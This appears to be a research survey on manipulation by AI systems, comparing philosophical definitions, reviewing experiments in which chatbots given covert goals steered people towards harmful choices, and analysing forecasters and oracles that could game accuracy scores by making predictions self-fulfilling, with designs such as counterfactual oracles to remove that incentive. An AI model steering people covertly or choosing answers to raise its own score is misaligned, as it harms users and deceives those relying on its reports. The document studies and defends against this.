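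Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys proposed accounts of manipulation and separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when it is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's fears until she reveals where she hid a bomb has manipulated her, but he may well be justified. A forecast can likewise be both manipulative and justified.

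### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) compares several kinds of influence through the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out late, so longer hours would bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can weigh the argument or the offer and refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, and they can't afford to lose the job, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. They still know what is happening and why they gave in. If she makes the threat but has no power to sack anyone, she is deceiving them.

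Manipulation can involve true statements as well as deception. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a flight and tells you about real plane crashes. Wording matters too. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate than if she mentions a 10 per cent death rate.

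Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters people's choices without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge. Susser and colleagues consider a nudge manipulative only if it is hidden and exploits a weakness, so a nutrition label is not manipulative. They are less sure about a Minnesota state campaign that told residents that 90 per cent of them paid their taxes. The figure was true, but residents may not have realised that the state was using it to get the other 10 per cent to pay.

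### Rival accounts of manipulation

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would do this if, as people imagine, an unnoticed message could make them buy a drink. Taken strictly, this idea excludes nearly everything people call manipulation. Someone who exaggerates the dangers of an option, or makes a friend feel guilty for preferring it, still gives the friend something to think about. But if any non-rational influence counts, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a job interview are manipulation too.

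False forecasts are also a problem for this account, because depositors who withdraw their money after reading an invented figure may be reasoning well from it. Massimo Renzo's version, which Noggle describes, handles such cases better. On Renzo's view, a manipulator uses people's ability to respond to reasons and turns it against them, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

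Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Shakespeare's Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. Nagging is a counterexample, since a teenager who asks for a phone every day until his parents give in has not tricked them.

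Susser and colleagues offer a different counterexample. You plan to spend the evening drinking martinis, though you agree you shouldn't. Friends who know you worry about your weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink. Your decision is better than your original plan, but you would feel manipulated if you found out why they posted the articles.

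Supporters of the trickery account also disagree about whether the manipulator must believe that what he offers is faulty, or whether it only has to be faulty. This matters for AI systems because it is unclear whether they believe anything, but the figures they publish can be false either way.

Nagging fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Writing about medical consent in 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Manipulation doesn't always involve pressure, though. Iago tricks Othello without it, and most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Some pressure also isn't manipulative, such as a library fine for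 keeping a book too long.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is hard to define, since few smokers know the psychology behind a graphic warning on a cigarette packet. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers don't need to know it, because they correctly assume that health officials put the warning there to discourage smoking. If the alcohol lobby had bribed the officials to add the warning, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, that assumption would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. Similarly, readers of a forecast normally assume that the forecaster chose the figure because the evidence supported it.

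Blatant guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the account of manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who knows that a friend is playing on her guilt either can't resist, in which case the friend has coerced her, or can resist but gives in for a bad reason. This reply preserves the definition, but it groups an overwhelming guilt trip with a threat at gunpoint and a milder one with an argument. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines online manipulation more narrowly, requiring that the hidden influence also exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions.

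Michael Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness. A manipulator tries to influence someone without caring whether his method shows her any reason to do what he wants. This fits Noggle's example of an algorithm that tries out different layouts and notifications and keeps whichever ones sell the most. It counts as manipulation, even though nobody planned a trick, because nobody checked whether the winning layout gave shoppers a reason to buy. The definition may be too broad. A man who dresses up for a date rarely asks whether his jacket gives her a reason to like him, and it seems harsh to call him a manipulator. The definition may also be too narrow, since it would exclude the friends who posted the articles about calories, who chose ones that gave you a good reason not to drink.

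Some philosophers think no definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on how many of certain features an influence has, such as being hidden or exploiting weaknesses. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is better to identify the feature people object to and ask whether it really is objectionable.

### Manipulation without a mind

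Most of these accounts were designed for people, who have intentions, and an algorithm trained on clicks may have none. But even people can perhaps manipulate others without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and that seems to be why she gives them, though she doesn't realise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several options for machines. One could drop the requirement of intent, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

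Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and discuss how to measure each one.

Developers can check for an incentive to influence people by drawing a cause-and-effect diagram, like those of Everitt and colleagues, and looking for a path from the system's outputs to its reward that runs through someone's beliefs or behaviour. Deciding what belongs in the diagram can be hard, because there is no clear boundary between a person's beliefs and her preferences. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, because training may never lead the system to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since even an untrained system producing random outputs has a remote chance of writing a highly manipulative message.

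Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean that a system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect its objective, which does not require consciousness. Researchers could test for this by changing how the system's outputs affect the world and seeing whether it adapts. Suppose a bank has a 60 per cent chance of failing if nobody sees a forecast, and the same chance if a forecast of 60 per cent is published. A forecaster that only estimates the risk will give 60 per cent whether or not it expects readers. One that gives 60 per cent in private and 65 per cent in public has adapted to its influence. Stricter tests also check whether the system chose the best available action according to its own model of the world, but researchers can't easily extract such a model from a language model.

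Intent to change someone's beliefs is not enough to make influence manipulative, because a tutoring program may plan how to change a pupil's beliefs about algebra with her full agreement. Whether manipulation requires intent is disputed. A definition without it could include a system that produced a harmful message only once, while trying outputs at random. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, so a definition that requires it is hard to apply.

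Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers could measure it by asking users, but users may misunderstand the system, and some people tend to say yes when asked whether an app has changed them. A rough substitute is to test how well users can predict what the system will do. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence that a person knows about persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. Nagging is a problem for this view, as it was for Susser and colleagues, because it is done openly. Covertness is not sufficient for manipulation, because most people don't understand the route planners and spam filters they use every day, and these tools don't usually manipulate them.

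To measure harm, researchers should compare how a person changed with how she would have changed without the system. Her earlier state is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps someone informed. "Without the system" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the choice can determine whether the change looks harmful. Even clear harm doesn't show that someone was manipulated, since a doctor's honest advice can turn out badly, and manipulation can be beneficial, as the articles about calories were for you.

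### Two tests in use

The Google DeepMind paper *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It treats such influence as harmful in itself, which it calls process harm, and distinguishes this from any bad results, or outcome harm. The researchers test the company's own models for both. They estimate process harm by counting manipulative cues in a model's messages, both when they tell it to use such cues and when they only give it a covert goal. They estimate outcome harm by measuring how much people's beliefs and behaviour change after talking to the model, compared with people who read information cards. Because good arguments can also change people, they call this measure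 "persuasive efficacy".

The European Union's AI Act has a narrower test. Article 5(1)(a), in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

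Akbulut and colleagues use a lower threshold for harm in their experiments, partly because causing participants significant harm would be unethical. According to the Act's preamble, the prohibition can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The word "purposefully" is harder to apply to objective-driven manipulation, because the system learns the technique without any designer intending it.

### Five predictions

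The accounts can be compared by applying them to the same five messages. Suppose an AI system delivers each one, so that the Act could apply.

- **Collision alert:** An alarm sounds in a cockpit and the pilots turn away.
- **Central bank:** The bank announces that it expects to keep interest rates low for two years, because it openly wants people to borrow and spend.
- **Coach:** An athlete has a 40 per cent chance of winning, but her coach tells her that she will win.
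- **Election forecaster:** The forecaster estimates that a candidate has an 80 per cent chance but publishes 55 per cent, so that her supporters will turn out to vote.
- **Relapse app:** An app tells a recovering drinker that he has an 80 per cent chance of relapsing this week. This is accurate once he has read it, because it discourages him, but his chance would have been 40 per cent if the app had said nothing. The developers score the app on accuracy, and it has learned that such messages make users easier to predict.

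| Is it manipulation? | Collision alert | Central bank | Coach | Election forecaster | Relapse app |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any non-rational influence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trickery | No | No | If she takes it literally | Yes | Perhaps |
| Pressure | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | No | If she takes it literally | Yes | Yes |
| Carelessness | No | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
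| Akbulut and colleagues' definition | No | No | If she takes it literally | Yes | Probably |
| Prohibited by Article 5(1)(a) | No | No | No | Unlikely | Possibly |

The alarm works partly by startling the pilots. If all non-rational influence counted as manipulation, the alarm would too, which is a good reason to reject that version of the account. The pilots know what the alarm is for, and it warns them of a real danger. The central bank is also steering people, and its forecast may come true because they believe it, but it does this openly. If it secretly planned to raise rates next year, it would be deceiving them.

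The coach's case depends on how the athlete understands him. If she knows that coaches say such things to encourage people, she won't form a false belief about her chances. The carelessness account is harder to apply, because he may have considered whether she has reason to be confident but not cared whether she has reason to expect a win.

The election forecaster is lying, but the voters reason normally about the false figure, so the account based on non-rational influence misses a clear case of manipulation. The forecaster's wish for more people to vote may make the lie easier to excuse, but the lie is still manipulative. The Act probably wouldn't prohibit it, because it would be hard to show that voting had caused anyone significant harm.

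The relapse app shows the user nothing false. On the trickery account, whether it manipulates him depends on whether his despair suits his situation. It suits an 80 per cent risk, but it also created that risk. The influence is hidden because he assumes the app is reporting his risk, when it has selected a message that raises it. A relapse could be significant harm, so this is the case most likely to fall under the Act. A court would still have to decide whether an accurate figure can impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.

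None of the five messages imposes a penalty on people who ignore it, so none is manipulative on the pressure account. Forecasters could exert pressure in other ways, but not just by giving the figure.

### An oracle that chooses between true answers

An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. Suppose a newspaper asks one how likely a bank is to fail, and a forecast of either 50 or 90 per cent would prove accurate once published. The oracle chooses 90 per cent because that forecast scores better, and the newspaper prints it. The figure is accurate, and a depositor who withdraws her money after reading it is acting sensibly.

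The oracle has changed the depositors' situation. It hasn't bypassed anyone's reason or made the depositors respond badly to their reasons, so Renzo's version doesn't clearly apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar example by Joel Rudinow. A man who wants to get into a psychiatric ward fools a police officer into thinking he is suicidal. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules force her to admit him at the officer's request, so the man has manipulated her by arranging her circumstances. The oracle similarly changes what other depositors will do, which makes it sensible for each one to withdraw. Some philosophers call this manipulation, while Claudia Mills prefers to keep the word for influence on a person's mind.

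Whether the oracle has tricked anyone depends on what readers think the figure means. Many will assume, perhaps wrongly, that the bank was already in deep trouble before the newspaper printed the forecast. The oracle's answer encourages that assumption, much as true stories about plane crashes can make flying seem more dangerous than it is. A reader who takes the figure only as a prediction has no false belief.

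The case for calling this hidden influence is stronger. Readers assume the evidence determined the figure, but the evidence allowed two, and the oracle's score determined which one it gave. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens point out that people may rely on a prediction because the predictor has a good reputation or because others are relying on it. An oracle that keeps choosing the more predictable outcome will build an excellent record, so people will be more likely to believe its next answer. The narrower definition also requires the oracle to exploit a weakness, but Susser and colleagues count a lack of information as one, so the oracle probably meets this condition too.

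The oracle is also manipulative on Klenk's account, because it chose the answer for its score and disregarded what the depositors had reason to do. The answer does give them a good reason to withdraw, but the oracle did not choose it on that basis.

The oracle might not count as manipulative under either practical test. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues in a model's messages, and a single accurate number contains none. A bank failure could easily meet the Act's requirement of significant harm, but it is again unclear whether an accurate figure impairs anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

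Harm is difficult to assess here because it depends heavily on the baseline. A forecast of 90 per cent makes the bank 40 percentage points more likely to fail than a forecast of 50 per cent. But if the bank would have had a 5 per cent chance of failing with no forecast, both forecasts are harmful, and if it would have had a 95 per cent chance, both are helpful. Intent is easier to test, because developers could score both forecasts equally and see whether the oracle still tends to choose 90 per cent.

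The oracle had to give some answer, and either answer would have influenced people, but that doesn't excuse choosing the one with the better score. Defenders of nudges also argue that influence is unavoidable, since a surgeon must describe a risk in one way or another. Noggle replies with the example of a man on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway carriage, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. The man deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse him for using it to his advantage. However, the oracle still needs some way to choose, and picking 50 per cent because it is better for the bank would also be steering people.

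Disclosure could change some of these verdicts, but only if it is specific. If the newspaper said only that the oracle chooses its answers for accuracy, readers would probably be reassured. The newspaper would have to explain that a prediction of 50 per cent would also have come true and that the oracle chose 90 per cent because of its score. The influence would then be open, and readers would have no reason to think the bank had been in deep trouble all along. The choice would still be careless, because the oracle made it without regard to the depositors' reasons.

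Disclosure might not save the bank, because a depositor who understood the prediction's influence should still withdraw her money if she expected others to withdraw theirs. Under Carroll and colleagues' distinction, this influence would count as coercion, because she knows about it but hasn't agreed to it. That is an odd result, since nobody has threatened her.

The explanation could also make the forecast wrong. A forecast of 90 per cent led to a 90 per cent chance of failure when readers didn't know how the oracle had chosen that figure. If some readers leave their money in the bank after reading the explanation, the chance might fall to 70 per cent. The oracle would then need to find a figure that stays true when the newspaper prints it with the explanation, and there might again be more than one.

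The newspaper could instead tell the bank's supervisor about both answers before it prints either. If she chose 50 per cent because it was better for the bank, and the newspaper printed her reason with the figure, the forecast would be much more like the central bank's announcement. The depositors would still not have agreed to it, but they would know who chose the figure and why.

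## How far AI systems can move beliefs and choices

Even if a system's score rewards steering people and training teaches it how, the steering works only if the system has enough influence over them. Four recent studies measured how much influence chatbots have in conversation. In all four, the researchers told the model what to make people believe or choose, so the results show what models can do when instructed to influence people.

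### Against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading chatbots, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several kinds of human persuader. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

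| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

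Much of the AI's lead came from its writing speed. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a forecaster would have much more influence if it discussed its forecast with each reader than if it only published a number.

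### Assistants with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how people make decisions when the AI assistant advising them isn't on their side. The 233 participants considered either three imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product that didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget and one with a costly subscription.

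Participants rated a set of options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an AI assistant. The assistant was based on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. One group had a neutral assistant. The second group's assistant had instructions to steer participants towards a particular harmful option. The third group's assistant had the same instructions and a list of established psychological tactics.

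In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases with the second assistant and 41.5 per cent with the third, compared with 12.8 per cent with the neutral one. For purchases, they did so in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative assistant. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 35.8 per cent in its abstract and 28.3 per cent in its results, both well below the rate with the manipulative assistants. The list of tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched.

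Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13 per cent of those with the second assistant and 29 per cent of those with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. Real shoppers might be harder to mislead because they can look up a product, whereas the products in this experiment had no names. Participants also lost nothing by choosing badly.

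### Counting tactics and measuring effects

Counting manipulative tactics in a model's messages is cheaper than measuring how people change, and it doesn't expose anyone to the model, so the counts would be useful if they correlated with the changes. Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to a model that was given a covert goal but told not to deceive them, and others to a model that was told to pursue such a goal using manipulative tactics. The rest read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to slanted reading, which is less than the conversation's total effect.

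The table gives percentages calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios. The rows on changing sides include only people who started on the other side, while the rows on money include everyone.

| | Slanted cards | AI with a covert goal | AI also told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
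| Funds: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Funds: invested part of a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Supplements: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Supplements: gave up part of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the model instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the other model. Yet the two models changed people's minds about equally often (49 and 46 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant.

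People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show that appealing to guilt makes people harder to persuade, because the model may have tried it mostly on people who were already resisting. The counts of each tactic are also uncertain, because the language model that identified the tactics was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set chosen for its difficult cases.

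In the other two domains, telling the model to use tactics sometimes made it more effective. With supplements, 55 per cent of people changed sides when the model was told to use tactics, compared with 41 per cent when it wasn't. Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell whether the tactics caused this difference.

A low count is therefore poor evidence that a model has little influence. In the investment task, the model with only a covert goal got 62 per cent of people to change sides, compared with 35 per cent for the cards. But a large effect doesn't necessarily mean that the model manipulated people. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may simply help people understand the funds better.

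### From beliefs to actions

Conversations with Gemini changed people's beliefs more consistently than what they did with money. The conversations increased investment but did not significantly increase donations to policy campaigns or spending on supplements. The investment measure also counted people who invested in their own final choice of funds after rejecting the model's advice.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger effect on action in their fourth experiment. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is good evidence that a chatbot can change what people do, at least when the action costs a pound or less and helps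 a well-known charity.

Most of the effect on beliefs faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The other three studies measured only immediate effects.

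The longer an outcome takes to be settled, the more this fading would limit a forecaster. If a forecast frightens depositors on Friday, their fear only has to last until Monday, but a forecast about next year's election would have to be repeated. None of the studies tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect.

### Exposing tactics during a conversation

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether people resist manipulation better if they can see it happening. Their 488 American participants asked a Gemini model for advice. The model had a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone with a question about money towards risky decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used an interface called DISARM.

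After the model's third reply, DISARM showed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under manipulative replies showed whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. When users clicked a reply, the interface highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained its possible effect on them and the hidden incentive it might serve. Users could also open a summary of the tactics and incentives in the whole conversation.

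People with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the model promoted, compared with 3.3 points for people with DISARM. DISARM also made people less willing to act on the advice, but this effect (0.52 standard deviations) was smaller than its effect on how ethical they thought the model was (0.85). The experiment measured whether people intended to act on the advice, but not whether they did.

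The warnings clearly helped, but the experiment can't show which part of them mattered. No participants saw only the opening notice, which might have accounted for most of the effect. The model was also instructed to back off when people resisted, so the warnings may have worked partly by increasing resistance, which made the model push less hard. The experiment didn't include an honest assistant for comparison, so it is unclear whether a similar interface would make people reject good advice.

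DISARM also used information that a real interface would lack, because its labels came from the model's own plan, in which the model chose a tactic and an incentive before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, but two researchers agreed only moderately about 100 replies, and an automated classifier's agreement with them was little better than chance. Labelling a forecast would be even harder, because an accurate figure contains no manipulative phrase to highlight.

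### Testing a forecaster

None of these four studies tested a system that influenced people to make its own forecast come true. The two-box experiments involved forecasts but no real predictor, and the chatbots that learned manipulation from user feedback were trained on simulated users. A forecaster trained for accuracy would have no instructions to persuade anyone, so it would have to learn that influencing people improves its score, and in which direction to influence them.

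The existing results may also overstate or understate a forecaster's influence. Three of the four studies recruited paid participants online, and the stakes were imaginary or no more than a few pounds. People might be more careful with their savings, but they might also trust an assistant they had used for months more than an unfamiliar one in an experiment. Google DeepMind's announcement of its results (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

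A direct test could use a small goal that researchers can check, such as completing a week of daily walks. A language model would read each volunteer's answers to a questionnaire, then write her a message with the probability that she will finish and a short explanation. The researchers would train two copies of the model by reinforcement learning and reward both only for accuracy. During training, volunteers would read the first copy's messages before the week began, but the second copy's messages would stay sealed until the week ended. Only the first copy could therefore improve its score by influencing people.

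Next, the researchers would stop the training and randomly assign new volunteers to read a message from the first copy, a message from the second copy, or nothing. They would also use sealed forecasts from the second copy to identify volunteers in all three groups with similar chances of finishing. The second copy's messages might affect people by accident, so the evidence of learned steering would be the additional effect of the first copy's messages in pushing people toward whichever outcome made them easier to predict.

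Suppose some volunteers have a 30 per cent chance of finishing, and a discouraging message lowers it to 20 per cent. Under the quadratic score, the penalty for unpredictability falls from 0.21 to 0.16. With about 290 volunteers in each group, the researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference in how many finished. Training could also find the effect with about 150 forecasts of each kind, which would be enough for the gain in score to reach twice its standard error. The bank example, where the forecast had much less influence, required 79,000.

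The researchers would check the first copy's explanations for false or misleading statements to find out whether it had manipulated people. They could also tell some volunteers how the training had shaped the messages and see whether the effect remained. The goal would have to be safe to abandon, because a forecaster that learned to steer people might talk them out of it.

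## Ways to stop a forecaster from steering

In the proposed walking experiment, the second copy of the forecaster could not gain by influencing volunteers, because its messages stayed sealed until the week was over. But people can't use forecasts that always stay sealed, so researchers have proposed several ways to remove the incentive to influence people while still giving them forecasts to read.

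### Grading only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle. Each time the oracle answers a question, a random process has a small chance of hiding the answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome, grades the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule and rewards the oracle accordingly. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

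The oracle has to answer before the erasure is decided, so its best answer is the one that would score highest if nobody read it. Frightening depositors doesn't increase its reward, because depositors see only the answers that get zero reward. Everitt and colleagues draw this as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, with the reward depending only on the second.

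Suppose a bank has a 50 per cent chance of failing if nobody reads a forecast, and a chance of 0.45 + 0.25p if people read a forecast of p. The oracle answers 50 per cent. It has no incentive to influence people by exaggerating, whereas an ordinary score-maximising forecaster would publish 65 per cent. But publishing the oracle's answer still raises the chance of failure to 57.5 per cent, which makes the answer 7.5 points too low.

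Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this loss of accuracy in a small simulation, in which a neural network forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and people read a forecast of 6, it earned 7.8. The network learned only from hidden answers, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed too low. An accurate published forecast for that company would have been 10.5.

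The usefulness of a forecast that assumes nobody will act on it depends on what the forecast is for. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted harm. A supervisor deciding whether to step in at a bank needs to know how likely it is to fail if nobody acts on a forecast, and this kind of forecast gives her that figure. An investor who reads the same figure in a newspaper has the wrong number, because he wants to know the chance of failure after everyone else has read it too. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* favors the supervisor's kind of question in public administration, arguing that counterfactual predictions can support both officials' decisions and public discussion of them.

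Withholding an answer may also affect the events being predicted. If a newspaper prints the oracle's forecast every Friday but leaves the space blank one week, depositors may suspect that it is hiding something. The oracle would then be predicting a bank run caused by the missing forecast. Frequent erasures would make blanks seem normal, but they would also leave more users without answers. Rare erasures slow learning, since if one answer in a hundred is erased, developers need 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded answers.

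The method also depends on what users do after an erasure. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Two companies could create this problem by accident if each ran its own oracle with its own random erasures. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the world model the oracle uses for planning. Users then see every answer, but the quality of the forecasts is limited by the quality of that model.

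The design also assumes that the oracle responds only to the reward for the current question. A participant in the forum discussion *Problems with counterfactual oracles* warns that this may be hard to ensure. If training favours versions that do well over many questions, an answer that people read on Monday could make Tuesday's question easier, and Tuesday's answer might be one that counts toward the reward. Krueger and colleagues found this kind of incentive when they used population-based training.

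Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. This prevents a long manipulative message, but a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run even if it is a single number. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for this oracle are those where answering makes an unlikely outcome likely.

### Rewarding honest advice about a decision

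Some forecasts can affect the outcome only through one person's decision. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without the care and a 20 per cent risk with it. The best-scoring forecast for them is exactly 70 per cent, which is just low enough that they don't get the care.

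The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. But an adviser can then lie about whichever option it doesn't want the hospital to choose. In the earlier example, the bank rescue had a 50 per cent chance of success and the sale had a 25 per cent chance. The adviser got the bank supervisor to choose the sale, which was more predictable, by reporting 20 per cent for the rescue.

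A decision market has the same problem. Traders bet on how each option would turn out, the decision-maker uses the prices to choose one, and bets on the options not chosen are cancelled. Hudson cites a 2011 result by Chen and colleagues that such a system can reward honesty if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen.

Suppose the supervisor takes the option with the better forecast nine times out of ten and the other option one time in ten. She divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option she took, so a score for the less likely option is multiplied by ten. On average, the adviser then receives the sum of its scores for both forecasts, whichever option it makes look better. Honest forecasts score 0.75 for the rescue and 0.8125 for the sale, for a total of 1.5625. Reporting 20 per cent for the rescue lowers the total to 1.4725.

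The drawback is that one time in ten she sells a bank she believes she should rescue. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to taking very bad options at random, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. Choosing the bad options less often helps, but a forecaster then needs far more training data to learn about them.

Hudson's joint scoring rules avoid the need to randomise by using at least two advisers. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the adjusted scores always add up to zero. The supervisor judges each option by the most favourable forecast any adviser gives it, then picks the option that looks best.

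Suppose both advisers report a 20 per cent chance for the rescue and 25 per cent for the sale. The supervisor chooses the sale, and each adviser earns zero. If one adviser instead reports the true 50 per cent for the rescue, she chooses the rescue, and the honest adviser outscores the other by 0.09. Overstating an option's chances fails too. If one adviser gives the sale a 60 per cent chance, she chooses the sale, and an adviser who reports the true 25 per cent outscores the first by about 0.12.

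This works because an unpredictable outcome lowers both advisers' scores by the same amount, so subtracting one score from the other leaves only the difference in their accuracy. Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for every adviser to report honestly, meaning that no adviser can gain by changing its report alone, and that the supervisor gets the best option in every equilibrium. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum form has the property, so ordinary competition between forecasting companies is unlikely to produce it by accident.

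The proof assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities and that the listed options capture everything the forecasts can influence. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, an adviser could still influence what she orders. Hudson shows that the person asking can split the options more finely and search them by repeatedly ruling out half, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options. Advisers have only a weak incentive to be honest about options nobody takes, but she can strengthen it by sometimes choosing at random among options she finds acceptable.

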